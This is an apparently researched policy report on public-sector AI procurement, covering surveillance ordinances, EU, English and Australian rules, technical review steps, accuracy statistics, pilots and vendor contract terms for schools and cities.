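Surveillance technology ordinances impose the strongest check before purchase because they require elected officials to approve the technology in public. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first in 2016. Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco and perhaps twenty other cities and counties now have one. These ordinances address Crump's complaint that officials barely knew they had approved some police equipment.

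Under San Francisco's 2019 law, for example, a department that wants surveillance technology must first write a policy on what the technology is for, what data it collects, who may see the data and how long the city keeps it. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, must then approve the policy by ordinance before the department may acquire the technology.

San Francisco's ordinance covers grants, donations, borrowed equipment and technology that the city gets without paying. It also applies when a department wants to use technology it already has for a purpose that the approved policy doesn't cover. A gift of surveillance software like the one Palantir made to New Orleans would have needed a vote in San Francisco.

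Supervisors can approve a system without anyone testing its accuracy. Voters also weakened the San Francisco law in March 2024, so the police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. These ordinances mostly don't cover other kinds of AI, since they generally exempt ordinary office software. A department would need a vote for a new camera network, but not to start using a chatbot to answer residents' letters.

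### Europe, England and Australia

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places most of its duties on vendors. It classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding school admissions, grading students' work and watching for cheating in exams. Vendors of such systems must manage their risks, document how they work and have them checked against the law's requirements before sale. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, which closely resemble those in the Texas act. A homework chatbot that only explains fractions is probably not high-risk.

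Public bodies such as schools and town councils have duties too. Before using most high-risk systems, they must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and register their use in an EU database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the EU has banned schools from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

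Buyers who don't want to wait can use model contract clauses written by a group of public procurement experts with support from the European Commission. The version published in March 2025 has a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover topics including data quality, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit. They are voluntary, so they apply only if a council attaches them to a contract and the vendor agrees.

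England has focused on product standards. The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and revised them as standards in January 2026. They are unusually specific about chatbots. A product for children should keep filtering harmful content throughout a long conversation, alert the school to signs of danger, and direct distressed children to human help. In the 2026 version, the department also warns against products that encourage emotional dependence, flatter children or give complete answers too readily.

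The English standards cover things that an American data privacy agreement leaves out, but they are only guidance. The department doesn't license products, and a vendor can sell one that falls short. Schools have a partial duty to consider the standards, because schools must have regard to the department's statutory guidance on keeping children safe, which refers to the standards. A school that ignored them would have to explain why after an incident.

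Education Services Australia, a company owned by Australia's education ministers, runs a shared assessment called Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S) for school systems across Australia and New Zealand. Vendors answer a long questionnaire and supply evidence. Assessors examine security, privacy and online safety, with extra questions for generative AI, and write a report for the participating education authorities. Small rural schools can then benefit from the same assessment as large city school systems.

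ST4S is not a law, so state and school authorities decide whether their schools may use a product that has not been assessed or that did poorly. An assessment also doesn't establish that an AI tutor teaches well. But ST4S saves thousands of schools from sending vendors the same questions, and it gives vendors a reason to answer them properly.

### Would these rules catch the usual ways around a review?

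The table shows which rules would require someone to review a free chatbot account, a piggyback contract or an added feature. It assumes that staff follow the rules.

| Rule | Free chatbot account | Piggyback contract | Added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | No, federal agencies only | No, federal agencies only | No, federal agencies only |
| Texas S.B. 1964 | Probably not, for a general chatbot | Yes, for heightened scrutiny systems | Yes, if it materially changes such a system or turns a product into one |
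| Ohio's duty to adopt a policy | Only if the district's policy does | Only if the district's policy does | Only if the district's policy does |
| Washington State's facial recognition law | No | Yes, for facial recognition | Yes, for facial recognition |
| San Francisco's surveillance ordinance | No | Yes, for surveillance technology | Yes, if it creates a surveillance use the policy doesn't cover |
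| San Francisco's AI inventory | Lists it at most, no review | Lists it, no review | Lists it if the department notices |
| Seattle's generative AI policy | Yes | Yes, if the software is new to the city | Unclear, because the city already has the software |
| Chapel Hill's generative AI procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their wording |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Only for a high-risk use, such as grading | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes, for high-risk uses |
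| England's product safety standards | No approval needed, but schools should consider them | Same | Same |

Piggyback contracts are the easiest of the three to cover. Most of these rules depend on what a system does or how the buyer uses it, so they apply even when another city negotiated the price. Free accounts are harder to cover because a general chatbot rarely fits the definition of a high-stakes or surveillance system.

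Chapel Hill's rule handles added features well because it covers any use of generative AI for work, including a new feature in existing software, even if the town has bought nothing. Employees still have to recognise the feature as generative AI and know that they are supposed to ask.

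## What should a technical review check, and how much can a small office do?

Few of the laws and policies that require a technical review explain how to do one. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a detailed public template that a city or school district fills in with its own job titles. Its seven steps run from a department's first request to yearly monitoring. The table below follows roughly the same order but adds a pilot and leaves out public consultation, which the coalition recommends for systems that carry a significant risk or attract particular public interest.

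| Step | What it settles | Documents | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | What the tool is for and whether it contains AI | Request form | The person who wants the tool |
| Sorting by risk | How much checking it needs | Short risk form | Someone who knows the work and the people affected |
| Security and privacy check | Whether the data is safe | Data processing agreement, security questionnaire, audit report | IT security staff, and a lawyer or privacy officer |
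| AI-specific check | How often the tool is wrong, and for whom | AI FactSheet, vendor's test results | Someone comfortable with basic statistics |
| Pilot | How it performs with local users | Test plan, log of errors | Teachers or clerks, and someone to count |
| Decision | Yes, no, or yes with conditions | Signed record with reasons | An official with the power to refuse |
| Recheck | Whether the answer still holds | Updated FactSheet, yearly report | The department that uses the tool |

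In a small district, one technology director may do most of this between other jobs.

### Intake and sorting

Staff often don't know whether a product contains AI. The coalition suggests asking whether the product uses data to make predictions or recommendations, whether it supports or replaces a human decision, and whether the vendor advertises it with words such as "personalized" or "adaptive". A yes to any of these is enough to treat the product as AI, and a clerk can answer the last question from the vendor's website.

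The department that wants the tool then has to fill in an impact form describing the problem, the alternatives it considered, what could happen if the AI is wrong, who can switch it off, and how the service would continue without it. None of this takes technical knowledge, and a department that can't answer probably isn't ready to buy. Eslami and colleagues point to a longer form used by the Canadian government, which has 51 questions on risk and 34 on how to reduce it. That is a lot for a town clerk to complete.

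The coalition sorts products into low, medium and high risk by severity of harm and the ability to opt out. Predictive policing and facial recognition always get a full review. Tutoring software that adapts to a student's data is medium risk if the family can choose the pathway and difficulty. When the level is unclear, the coalition advises picking the higher one. Its low-risk list is not entirely convincing, because it includes software that builds a comprehensive profile of a client from the data staff enter. At a homeless shelter, that profile could hold medical and immigration details.

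A wrong risk rating matters most when it is too low, because a low rating usually ends the review. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, which covers Australian government agencies, lets a low-risk project skip the full assessment only if one official recommends it and a senior sponsor is satisfied with the analysis. If any risk is medium or higher, the official must do the full assessment, change the project until the risks are low, or drop it. Even a town hall with two employees could require two people to agree before skipping a full assessment.

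The second person can come from outside IT. When Tempe, Arizona, assessed camera-analysis software for its public safety department, it brought in its chief diversity officer, who helped identify the risks and suggest limits on use.

### Security, privacy and the questions districts skip

Most offices already do part of the security and privacy check. Stateline reported that school districts typically ask a vendor for a signed data processing agreement and written answers about its security, then have the product vetted on legal, privacy and security grounds. The reviewer should also list every other company that will receive the data and find out how long the vendor keeps chats. After the PowerSchool breach, it makes sense to ask who can log in remotely and whether they need more than a password.

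Outside audits make security easier to check, because buyers can ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, two common kinds of evidence that a company manages security properly. Buyers have no comparable certificate for an AI model's accuracy or bias, which may be one reason reviews tend to be stronger on security than on anything else.

CoSN's 2026 survey shows a similar pattern. In its key findings, 56% of districts require vendors to provide information on safety (the detailed chart has 55%). Fewer require information on how well the product works with other systems (46%), how easy it is to use (45%), whether evidence supports its design (41%) or whether students with disabilities can use it (29%), and 31% require none of the five. None of these categories specifically covers how often an AI product gives wrong answers. Evidence comes closest, but respondents also found it the hardest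 to achieve, with 28% rating it difficult.

Federal rules require school districts' digital content to meet WCAG 2.1 AA, a technical standard for making websites and apps accessible to people with disabilities. The deadline is April 2027 for districts that serve large communities and 2028 for smaller ones. Only 11% of CoSN's respondents had written accessibility into their purchasing policies, and 31% didn't know how their district handled it. A reviewer can find the worst problems by trying to use the product with only a keyboard and a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud.

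### The AI FactSheet

A product can pass every security check and still not work, so many buyers also send vendors the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with open questions. Vendors describe the training data, the test data and conditions, their performance metrics and current scores, known biases, and the conditions in which the product performs badly. They also state whether customers can stay on the current model when a new one comes out, and whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias.

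Suppose a district is considering an AI reading tutor. A helpful vendor might write that it tested the tutor on 2,000 essays by American 11-year-olds, including 300 by English learners, and that the tutor misjudged 6% of all the essays but 11% of those by English learners. The district would then know to watch especially for errors with English learners in its own classrooms.

Vendors' answers often lack the detail a technical review needs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored them on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number.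 One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used public data, so buyers couldn't use them to compare products. Vendors did much better at describing what their products were for.

These vendors are probably more open than most, since they chose to fill in the form, often to join the coalition or attract customers. In interviews, some said that public records laws could reveal their answers to competitors. Others had built on a larger company's model and didn't know how it had been trained. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation, but they advise governments not to treat it as a technical evaluation. They suggest adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

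Even a complete answer can be hard to judge. A privacy official in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for an R-squared value and then wonders, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model's predictions account for. A value of 0.7 might be high enough to forecast how many clerks a helpline needs but far too low to decide which families get a home visit. R-squared also doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers. The groups that write templates for buyers have deliberately let each city set the acceptable level, and most public services have no standard test sets.

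If there is no standard, a buyer can compare the tool with whatever it would replace. A permit office could collect 100 real questions, have an experienced clerk and the chatbot answer them, and ask a second clerk to mark the answers without knowing whose they are. If the first clerk gets 4 wrong and the chatbot gets 15 wrong, those counts are more useful to the office than an R-squared value. A difference of one or two answers could easily be due to chance.

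### How a 99% accurate tool can be mostly wrong

Student safety monitoring software shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Suppose a tool scans the accounts of 10,000 students, 20 of whom are in real danger. It catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but they would look good in a vendor's advertising.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
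|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,880 | about 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of about 118 alerts (15%) are right. The vendor could still honestly call the tool 99% accurate, because it classifies about 99% of students correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate.

The result depends heavily on how rare real danger is. If the vendor had tested the same tool on 1,000 students, half of them in danger, the tool would have raised 450 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would have been correct. A reviewer therefore needs three numbers: the share of real cases the tool catches, the share of harmless cases it flags, and how common real cases were in the test.

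An office might reasonably accept a tool when only 15% of its alerts are correct. If a counsellor spends 15 minutes on each of the 118 alerts, the work takes about 30 hours, which is little time for finding 18 children in danger. But if the software sends alerts straight to the police at night, officers could visit about 100 families whose children are not in danger. The district has to decide who reads the alerts before it can decide whether the tool is good enough.

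### What a five-day pilot can show

Sumner County Schools in Tennessee wanted to improve middle school reading scores, which had stalled. It tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool that gives students immediate feedback, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom. It then expanded the pilot to half its sixth-grade classrooms and has kept the tool since. Starting small is sensible because a district can find out within a week whether students can log in and whether the teacher finds the feedback useful.

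A short pilot does much less to show that a tool is safe. If a tool fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n tries without a failure, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 tries without a failure, that limit is about 1%.

Suppose 25 students each had 12 exchanges with an AI tutor during a five-day pilot, 300 in all, and nobody saw a harmful reply. The true rate of harmful replies could still be close to 1%. If 10,000 students then used the tutor at the same pace, they would have 120,000 exchanges a week, and up to 1,200 of the replies could be harmful.

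The real upper limit on the failure rate is probably higher, because the 300 exchanges aren't independent. If all 25 students worked through the same 12 questions, the pilot tested something closer to 12 cases than 300, and 12 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

Rare situations may not come up in a pilot. If one student in 500 is in danger, as in the monitoring example, a class of 25 would include such a student in about one pilot in 20. Staff therefore have to create these cases on purpose. A school counsellor could write 300 varied messages in the voice of a distressed child and check the replies, which would take about 10 hours at two minutes each. This should happen before any student has access. Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board (SREB), which advises 16 states, told Stateline that districts should let adults test AI tools first.

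A pilot is better at revealing common problems, especially ones that a vendor's overall average would hide. Janice Mak, an education researcher at Arizona State University, described a pilot in which a middle school teacher and students noticed that an AI tool was unfairly penalizing or misreading English learners. A reviewer who only read documents might have missed the problem.

Sumner's second stage could also show whether the tool improves reading, since the other half of the classrooms provide a comparison. The comparison works only if the two halves were similar to begin with. If the most enthusiastic teachers went first, their students might have improved anyway. Stateline's article includes no scores from either group.

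### The decision and the recheck

A review makes a difference only if the reviewer can refuse the purchase. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, council policy or a similar rule required AI purchases to pass a review. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the purchase down. In other cities, reviewers could not refuse, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

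The record of the decision should name the approved use as well as the product. A general chatbot might be fine for drafting a library newsletter but not for drafting letters that refuse housing aid. If the approved list gives only the chatbot's name, staff could reasonably assume both uses are allowed.

Approval also needs an end date, since the product will change. The coalition recommends that vendors send a new FactSheet after any material change, and that the department report each year on accuracy, effectiveness and cost. An office that kept its 100 test questions can run them again in a few hours after each update. The office may have to do this without the vendor's help. One city that wanted to monitor its gunshot detection system got neither performance results nor advice from the vendor, so its staff developed their own measures.

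### Reviews in Allentown, Chicago and New York

Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, reviews AI programs in two phases. Its superintendent, Carol Birks, told Stateline that its non-negotiable conditions include student safety and data security. All user data and chat logs must remain the district's exclusive property, and vendors must state explicitly that they won't sell student data or use it to train AI. These are strong terms on data, but Stateline mentions no error rate that a product must meet. Birks said Allentown had built the staff capacity to do its own reviews but would still welcome state guidance.

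In December 2025, Chicago Public Schools began blocking unapproved AI products from outside companies on its network. Staff can use Gemini and Microsoft Copilot under agreements that bar the companies from training on or storing the district's data. Anyone who wants something else must check a catalogue of reviewed products or propose a new one. The district takes applications from vendors once a year and warns that approval can take up to a year and a half.

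Chicago Public Schools looks beyond data protection. In *Student Access to Generative AI*, the district judged that the safeguards in the leading chatbots fell short of its expectations for student safety and equity, so students have no direct access to them at school. Schools that want to pilot a generative AI tool must propose measures of success, and a committee checks the results at three points before making a final recommendation.

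In New York City, staff could use a tool with students only after it had passed a review of data privacy and security. By August 2026 the city had added AI standards that required vendors to disclose what their tools could do and barred them from training models on student data. But New York City Public Schools acknowledged in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that the review didn't cover bias or whether a tool helped students learn. Around the time it withdrew student-facing AI from younger grades in September, the school system promised to build the capacity to evaluate both.

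A state audit found that New York City's school system lacked a clear understanding of the data it collects on nearly 900,000 students, according to Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026). Checking how data is handled is the familiar half of a review, and if the country's largest district struggled with it, smaller districts can't be expected to do a full review of every product.

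### How many hours a review takes

Suppose a review takes four hours, which is enough to read the vendor's documents, check the agreement and try the product, but not to run a pilot. Instructure counted 3,001 digital tools that the average district had access to. Reviewing them all would take about 12,000 hours, or 6.7 years of one person's work at 1,800 hours a year. Many small districts have no more than three IT staff for everything. The count includes tools without AI, and a small district probably has fewer tools than average, but reviewing even 300 would take one person eight months. Yearly rechecks would repeat that work.

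So an office has to decide which tools get less than four hours. The calculations above suggest spending the time on tools whose mistakes reach many people or do serious harm, because those tools need the most testing to show they are safe. Staff can sort most tools at intake by asking how sensitive the data is and who suffers if the tool is wrong. An employee who uses AI to tidy a spreadsheet formula can often see that the formula is broken, but a student whom software wrongly flags as dangerous can't correct the mistake and may not know about it. MOREnet's *Vetting Process Flyer*, a one-page guide for school districts, similarly ranks software by the sensitivity of its data and the scope of its use when staff have to choose which privacy agreements to pursue first.

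A hypothetical district has 200 tools on its list. Of these, 170 receive no personal data, and staff check everything they produce. Another 25 hold student data or are tools that students use directly. The last five can affect a child's safety, grades or discipline. Five-minute reviews of the first group take about 14 hours, four-hour reviews of the second take 100, and 20-hour reviews of the last five take another 100. The total is 214 hours, or between five and six weeks of one person's time. Reviewing every tool for four hours would take 800 hours and give the riskiest tools a fifth as much time.

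Keeping the list of approved tools short saves more time than any review method. Most people use only a handful of the tools available, so a district could remove most of them without many people noticing. If a district blocks unapproved tools, as Chicago does, reviewers only have to check the tools people request. In CoSN's 2025 survey, 59% of districts kept a list of approved apps, up from 42% two years earlier. Low-risk requests need a quick route to approval, or staff will go around the list.

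A small office can also use work that others have already done, by joining another district's privacy agreement and asking vendors for test results that a larger buyer has already obtained. SREB's *AI Tool Procurement, Implementation and Evaluation* (2025), a checklist for schools, includes a request for at least three references from other schools or districts. Calling three references takes about an hour. The most useful references are those with similar students, and it's worth asking them what went wrong and whether they would buy the product again.

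States could save small offices far more time by reviewing products once for everyone, as Australia's school systems do. But when CoSN asked American technology leaders what role their state education agency should play in keeping students safe with AI tools, 55% wanted non-binding guidance and only 24% wanted a list of state-approved options. Some fear that the state would add requirements without paying for them. With guidance, though, each district still has to check products itself.

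A small office can't afford an adequate review of some products. An office with one technology director can check a meeting transcriber, and with help from teachers it can test a reading tutor. It probably can't establish whether a system accurately predicts which students will become violent, because too few cases occur locally to measure accuracy and the vendor controls the test data. A small district should turn down such a product unless someone independent has tested it on similar students.

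## How much can a buyer demand of a vendor, before and after signing?

A reviewer can judge an AI product only if the vendor answers questions about it, and many vendors don't. A buyer has the most power before it signs, while it can still choose another company or buy nothing. Afterwards it can usually insist only on what the contract requires.

### What vendors refused

The best evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues' interviews with 19 city employees. The table shows how many interviewees the study cites for each kind of refusal.

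| What the city wanted | Stage | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures for separate demographic groups | Judging the product | 3 |
| Whether the vendor would train its models on city data | Judging the product | 2 |
| Whether the training data included copyrighted material | Judging the product | 2 |
| Access to data the product collected on residents or staff | Under contract | 3 |
| A way to keep city data out of AI training | Under contract | 3 |
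| A way to opt out of added features | Under contract | 2 |
| Adequate training for staff | Under contract | 2 |

These are counts of people, so two of them may have meant the same vendor, and interviewees who weren't counted may never have asked. Some vendors also declined to complete the GovAI Coalition's disclosure form, called the AI FactSheet, or to answer questions about AI in a solicitation.

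Other vendors cooperated. One was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors that didn't cooperate, but their interviews ended in June 2024, when such questions were still new to many vendors.

### Do the vendors' reasons hold up?

Vendors often say the information buyers ask for is proprietary. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it would keep its methods off the FactSheet because "that's our edge". Withholding is reasonable for the prompts and fine-tuning that turn a general model into a permit assistant, since a competitor could copy them.

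Proprietary status is a poor reason for withholding a test result from a buyer. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a translation software vendor that called its accuracy score proprietary while an agency was trying to compare bidders. Nobody can build a translator just by knowing that a rival's gets, say, 94% of sentences right. The score might help a rival's sales staff, but a city has no duty to protect a vendor from that.

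Vendors' fear that public records requests will expose their answers is easier to address. Most states exempt trade secrets from disclosure, but a small company may not trust a city to apply the exemption. J.B. Branch, in a Federation of American Scientists proposal for schools, suggests publishing a summary of each high-risk system and giving regulators a more detailed appendix. A city could offer vendors a similar arrangement for test results.

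Vendors that build on another company's model have a good excuse for not describing its training data, but not for withholding their product's error rates. A company can test its own permit assistant no matter who made the underlying model.

A vendor that sells one product to everyone can't reasonably train a special model for one town. Polsky and Doty (who was working on AI for the city of San José at the time) see the single product as an advantage for buyers. A company doesn't want to meet one standard in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco, so terms that enough customers demand may become the terms for all of them. Selling one product also doesn't justify withholding information, since the vendor can run an accuracy test once and give every customer the result. Similarly, the vendor needs to build an off switch for an added feature only once.

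A single town still has little chance of getting the test. If the test costs the vendor $60,000 and each town brings in $5,000 of profit a year, the vendor saves money by letting one town leave. But if 13 towns threaten to leave together, the vendor could lose $65,000 in a single year, so running the test is cheaper.

### Where the buyer's position is weak

A city that has to sign before it can test a product may find out too late which terms it needed. Changing the terms later is slow. Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a non-profit that advises governments on purchasing, lists costly change requests that take 90 days or more among common contract problems.

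The same list includes automatic renewal hidden in the fine print. If a contract ends on 30 June 2029 and renews unless the city gives 90 days' notice, the city has until 1 April to object. If the employee who knew this has left, the city may miss the deadline and be bound for another term.

Kim and Kesari put the average length of state AI contracts at seven years, using a 2023 collection from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. A contract of that length signed in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, would run until 2029.

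Leaving a vendor also gets harder with time. Staff learn the vendor's system and the records may be difficult to export, so the city has less bargaining power at renewal than it had before signing.

Even a serious failure may not improve the next contract. Between 2013 and 2015, fraud detection software that Michigan had bought wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people. The state later replaced it under a ten-year contract with a projected cost of about $78 million. According to Kim and Kesari, neither contract had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits.

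After deployment, the city often has to check for itself whether the product works, as it did with the gunshot detection system whose vendor gave no help. Four interviewees had evaluated AI themselves, while seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job. One interviewee who liked doing evaluations pointed out that vendors can choose which results to report.

A vendor has little reason to look for its own failures, but it holds the records a city needs to find them. A contract could require a gunshot-detection vendor to hand over the time and place of every alert, which the city could compare with what officers found. The comparison would reveal false alarms, but not most of the shots the system missed.

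### The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement

The GovAI Coalition began after companies hesitated to answer questions from San José's privacy staff about privacy and data use. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, staff in other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. The following March, the GovAI Coalition (2024) published a set of templates, including the Vendor Agreement.

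The agreement is an addendum that a city attaches to its purchase contract. Its main clauses require the vendor to:

- complete an AI FactSheet and keep it accurate
- explain how the system generates its outputs
- demonstrate that it manages bias effectively
- have a plan for AI incidents and fix the problems they reveal
- give the government a way to monitor and audit performance

Attaching the FactSheet to the contract is probably the most useful of these, because a vendor that lets its answers go out of date is then in breach. The audit clause would have helped the city with the gunshot detector, but a right to audit helps only if somebody has time to use it. None of these clauses sets a maximum number of errors.

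Polsky and Doty expected that any vendor contracting with a coalition member would have to meet these standards. But most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to choose the items that mattered most to them. This lets each city drop what it can't enforce, but a vendor that objects to a clause in one city can point to another city that left it out.

Governments have adopted similar measures piecemeal. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy* makes the department overseeing a purchase responsible for requiring vendors to disclose AI and provide documentation on request. DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* covers a FactSheet, standard AI provisions and performance checks after the award. Virginia agencies complete the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* during procurement and use its findings on bias testing and training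 data to inform the contract.

It is unclear which companies have signed the Vendor Agreement or refused to, partly because the cities in the interviews are anonymous. Microsoft's September 2026 contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction is a clearer case of a large vendor accepting terms on how its AI behaves. But Microsoft helped set up the academy, so it may have been unusually willing to accept them.

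### Notice, performance, exit and indemnity

The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services (2025) offers model clauses that any agency could copy to cover features added after signing. The contractor must notify the agency in writing if its service starts to include generative AI that it hadn't reported, whether its own or a subcontractor's. It must also report certain changes to the system within 30 days, so it could arguably comply by announcing a new feature four weeks after switching it on. The agency may terminate a contract that presents an unacceptable risk.

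Requiring a vendor to get the buyer's consent before using AI is stronger than requiring notice. Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists a clause from ten state purchase agreements that forbids the seller to use AI products or services without the state's written authorization. So some sellers accept the term, though perhaps not ones whose main product is AI. Consent works only if the buyer can refuse the AI without losing the whole service, which means the contract has to require a way to turn the AI off.

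Buyers have a harder time getting vendors to guarantee accuracy than to agree to data protection terms. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a paper from a company that sells contract review software, lists limits on training, audit rights and incident reporting among the clauses becoming standard. Accuracy warranties and liability for false answers are still in dispute. The paper covers commercial contracts, but governments buy from many of the same companies.

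A vendor has some reason to resist a general promise of accuracy, because it can't control what people ask its chatbot. A buyer can ask for a narrower promise. For example, a permit office with 100 test questions could ask for a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the chatbot gets more than ten wrong after any update. The vendor then knows exactly what it is agreeing to, and the office can run the test itself.

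The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a short first term, renewal that depends on results, and a right to terminate with 60 to 90 days' notice. Kim and Kesari's rule is "no test, no renewal". Branch would add termination rights for civil rights concerns, data in a form the district can move elsewhere, and certified deletion. These are probably the best terms for a small buyer to insist on, because they are a small burden on a vendor whose product works. They are much less useful for the software that runs the whole office, because the buyer has no alternative to switch to.

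An indemnity clause determines who pays if someone sues. It can protect a town from ruinous costs if a hiring tool proves biased, provided the vendor is still in business and can pay. It doesn't help a resident who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's wrong advice and never sues.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers to learn what vendors can feasibly agree to, because unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. Federal suppliers have argued this more strongly. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, published a draft AI clause for its main schedule of contracts. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would bar vendors from training AI on government data or using the data for marketing. The law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) noted that the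 draft would also apply to the companies that supply the contractors' AI.

In April the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a suppliers' association, warned that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market. In August it thanked GSA for taking more time but still found the clause too broad. While the terms are still open, suppliers have an incentive to predict that companies will leave, so the warning is weak evidence that they would. The delay is better evidence that even the federal government, which spends nearly $700 billion a year on contractors, can't simply dictate terms.

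### Strong terms spread as easily as weak ones

More than four in five of the state AI contracts in EPIC's collection came through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing programme of the state procurement officials' association. Kim and Kesari warn that any gap in one of the programme's master contracts affects every government that joins it.

A good clause in a shared contract benefits every town that joins. Suppose a state's lawyers spend 200 hours winning audit rights, the right to approve new features, and a clean exit. If 400 towns join the contract, that works out to half an hour of legal work per town, for terms that a town of 5,000 people could not have negotiated alone. If the lawyers forget the clause on new features, all 400 towns go without it.

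Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems in 2018, and the Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) used them as the basis for the European Union's model clauses. Other buyers can use the model clauses instead of drafting their own, but the clauses are voluntary, so buyers still have to negotiate with vendors over them. San Francisco's schools had an easier time adopting San Bernardino's privacy terms because OpenAI had already agreed to them.

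In the United States, the GovAI Coalition opened a hub for shareable AI contracts in February 2025 (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). Buyers can search Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* for contracts to piggyback on or wording to reuse. By that August, members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts, according to the GovAI Coalition (2025). A listing means only that a government signed the contract, so a borough still has to check it for the clauses above.

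NASPO may be the best place to improve contract terms because so many contracts pass through it. Kim and Kesari want a working group there to write model clauses within 12 months. The clauses would cover at least data retention, bias testing, explanations for high-risk decisions, notice of breaches and performance benchmarks tied to renewal. States could adopt them without new legislation.

### State lists and certification

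Most school technology leaders would rather have guidance than rules from their state. But on student safety with AI tools, CoSN found that 39% wanted more than guidance, with 24% favoring a state list of approved options and 15% favoring formal requirements. For AI tools that teachers use in instruction, only 14% wanted an approved list. Support for formal requirements was highest for data privacy, at 18%. The respondents would have to carry out any mandate, and parents might well have answered differently.

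Branch's proposal fits these answers fairly well. A state would run an optional list of approved products, and vendors seeking a place on it would submit evidence about testing, disclosure and contract terms. Districts could still buy other products but would have to do their own full review. The state could revoke an approval, and it would help small vendors with the paperwork so that the list didn't favour large companies. Any AI tool's authorization would expire after three years unless the evidence supported renewal. Three years is a long time for a product whose model may change several times a year, so the list would also need to require vendors to report changes.

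City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they would like someone to vet AI products for them, for instance through third-party certification. The difficulty is finding adequate evidence to base a certificate on. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the GovAI Coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, and a complete one may still contain little information about performance.

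A useful certificate would require independent tests, and someone has to pay for them. Branch proposes that states require independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems used in schools, possibly through public universities, with grants for widely used products. A certificate would also have to specify the use it covers, because an AI tutor that works well for 16-year-olds who are fluent in English may fail 11-year-olds who are still learning it.

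### Can buying power replace regulation?

One argument for relying on buyers is that they can start now. A state purchasing office can change its templates this year, while a legislature may take several years to pass a law on vendors. Contracts are also concentrated, and EPIC found that the ten largest vendors held contracts potentially worth more than $715 million. Because the same companies sell to many governments, agreeing terms with a few of them could improve many purchases. Polsky and Doty thought California's standards might become national in this way.

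Johnson and colleagues doubt that the market will regulate itself. Several of their interviewees were frustrated at having to bargain for things they thought any company should provide, such as a clear account of how it would use residents' data. They wanted companies to have to provide these things before they could sell at all. Cities also have nothing to bargain with when AI arrives through free accounts and card purchases. Even when a city wins a good clause, usually only the city can enforce it, not residents or parents.

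The objections seem stronger, at least for small buyers. A large city or a group of states can win many concessions from a vendor, but a borough depends on what others have won. Some questions, such as how often a product fails in standard tests or whether the vendor trains on customers' data, have the same answer for every customer. A law could require vendors to answer them once, for everyone. Contracts are better suited to local matters, such as how many wrong answers a particular permit office can tolerate. CoSN's findings don't count against such a law, because the survey asked what role state education agencies should play, not what duties vendors should have.

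Regulation can also have gaps. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026), a model law from an education policy group, would have the state education department oversee the rules. But its definition of a generative AI teaching tool leaves out student monitoring systems and platforms that only teachers use to plan lessons. A district in a state that adopted this definition would still have to negotiate its own terms for monitoring software that flags children as dangerous.

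## What went wrong in known school and city purchases?

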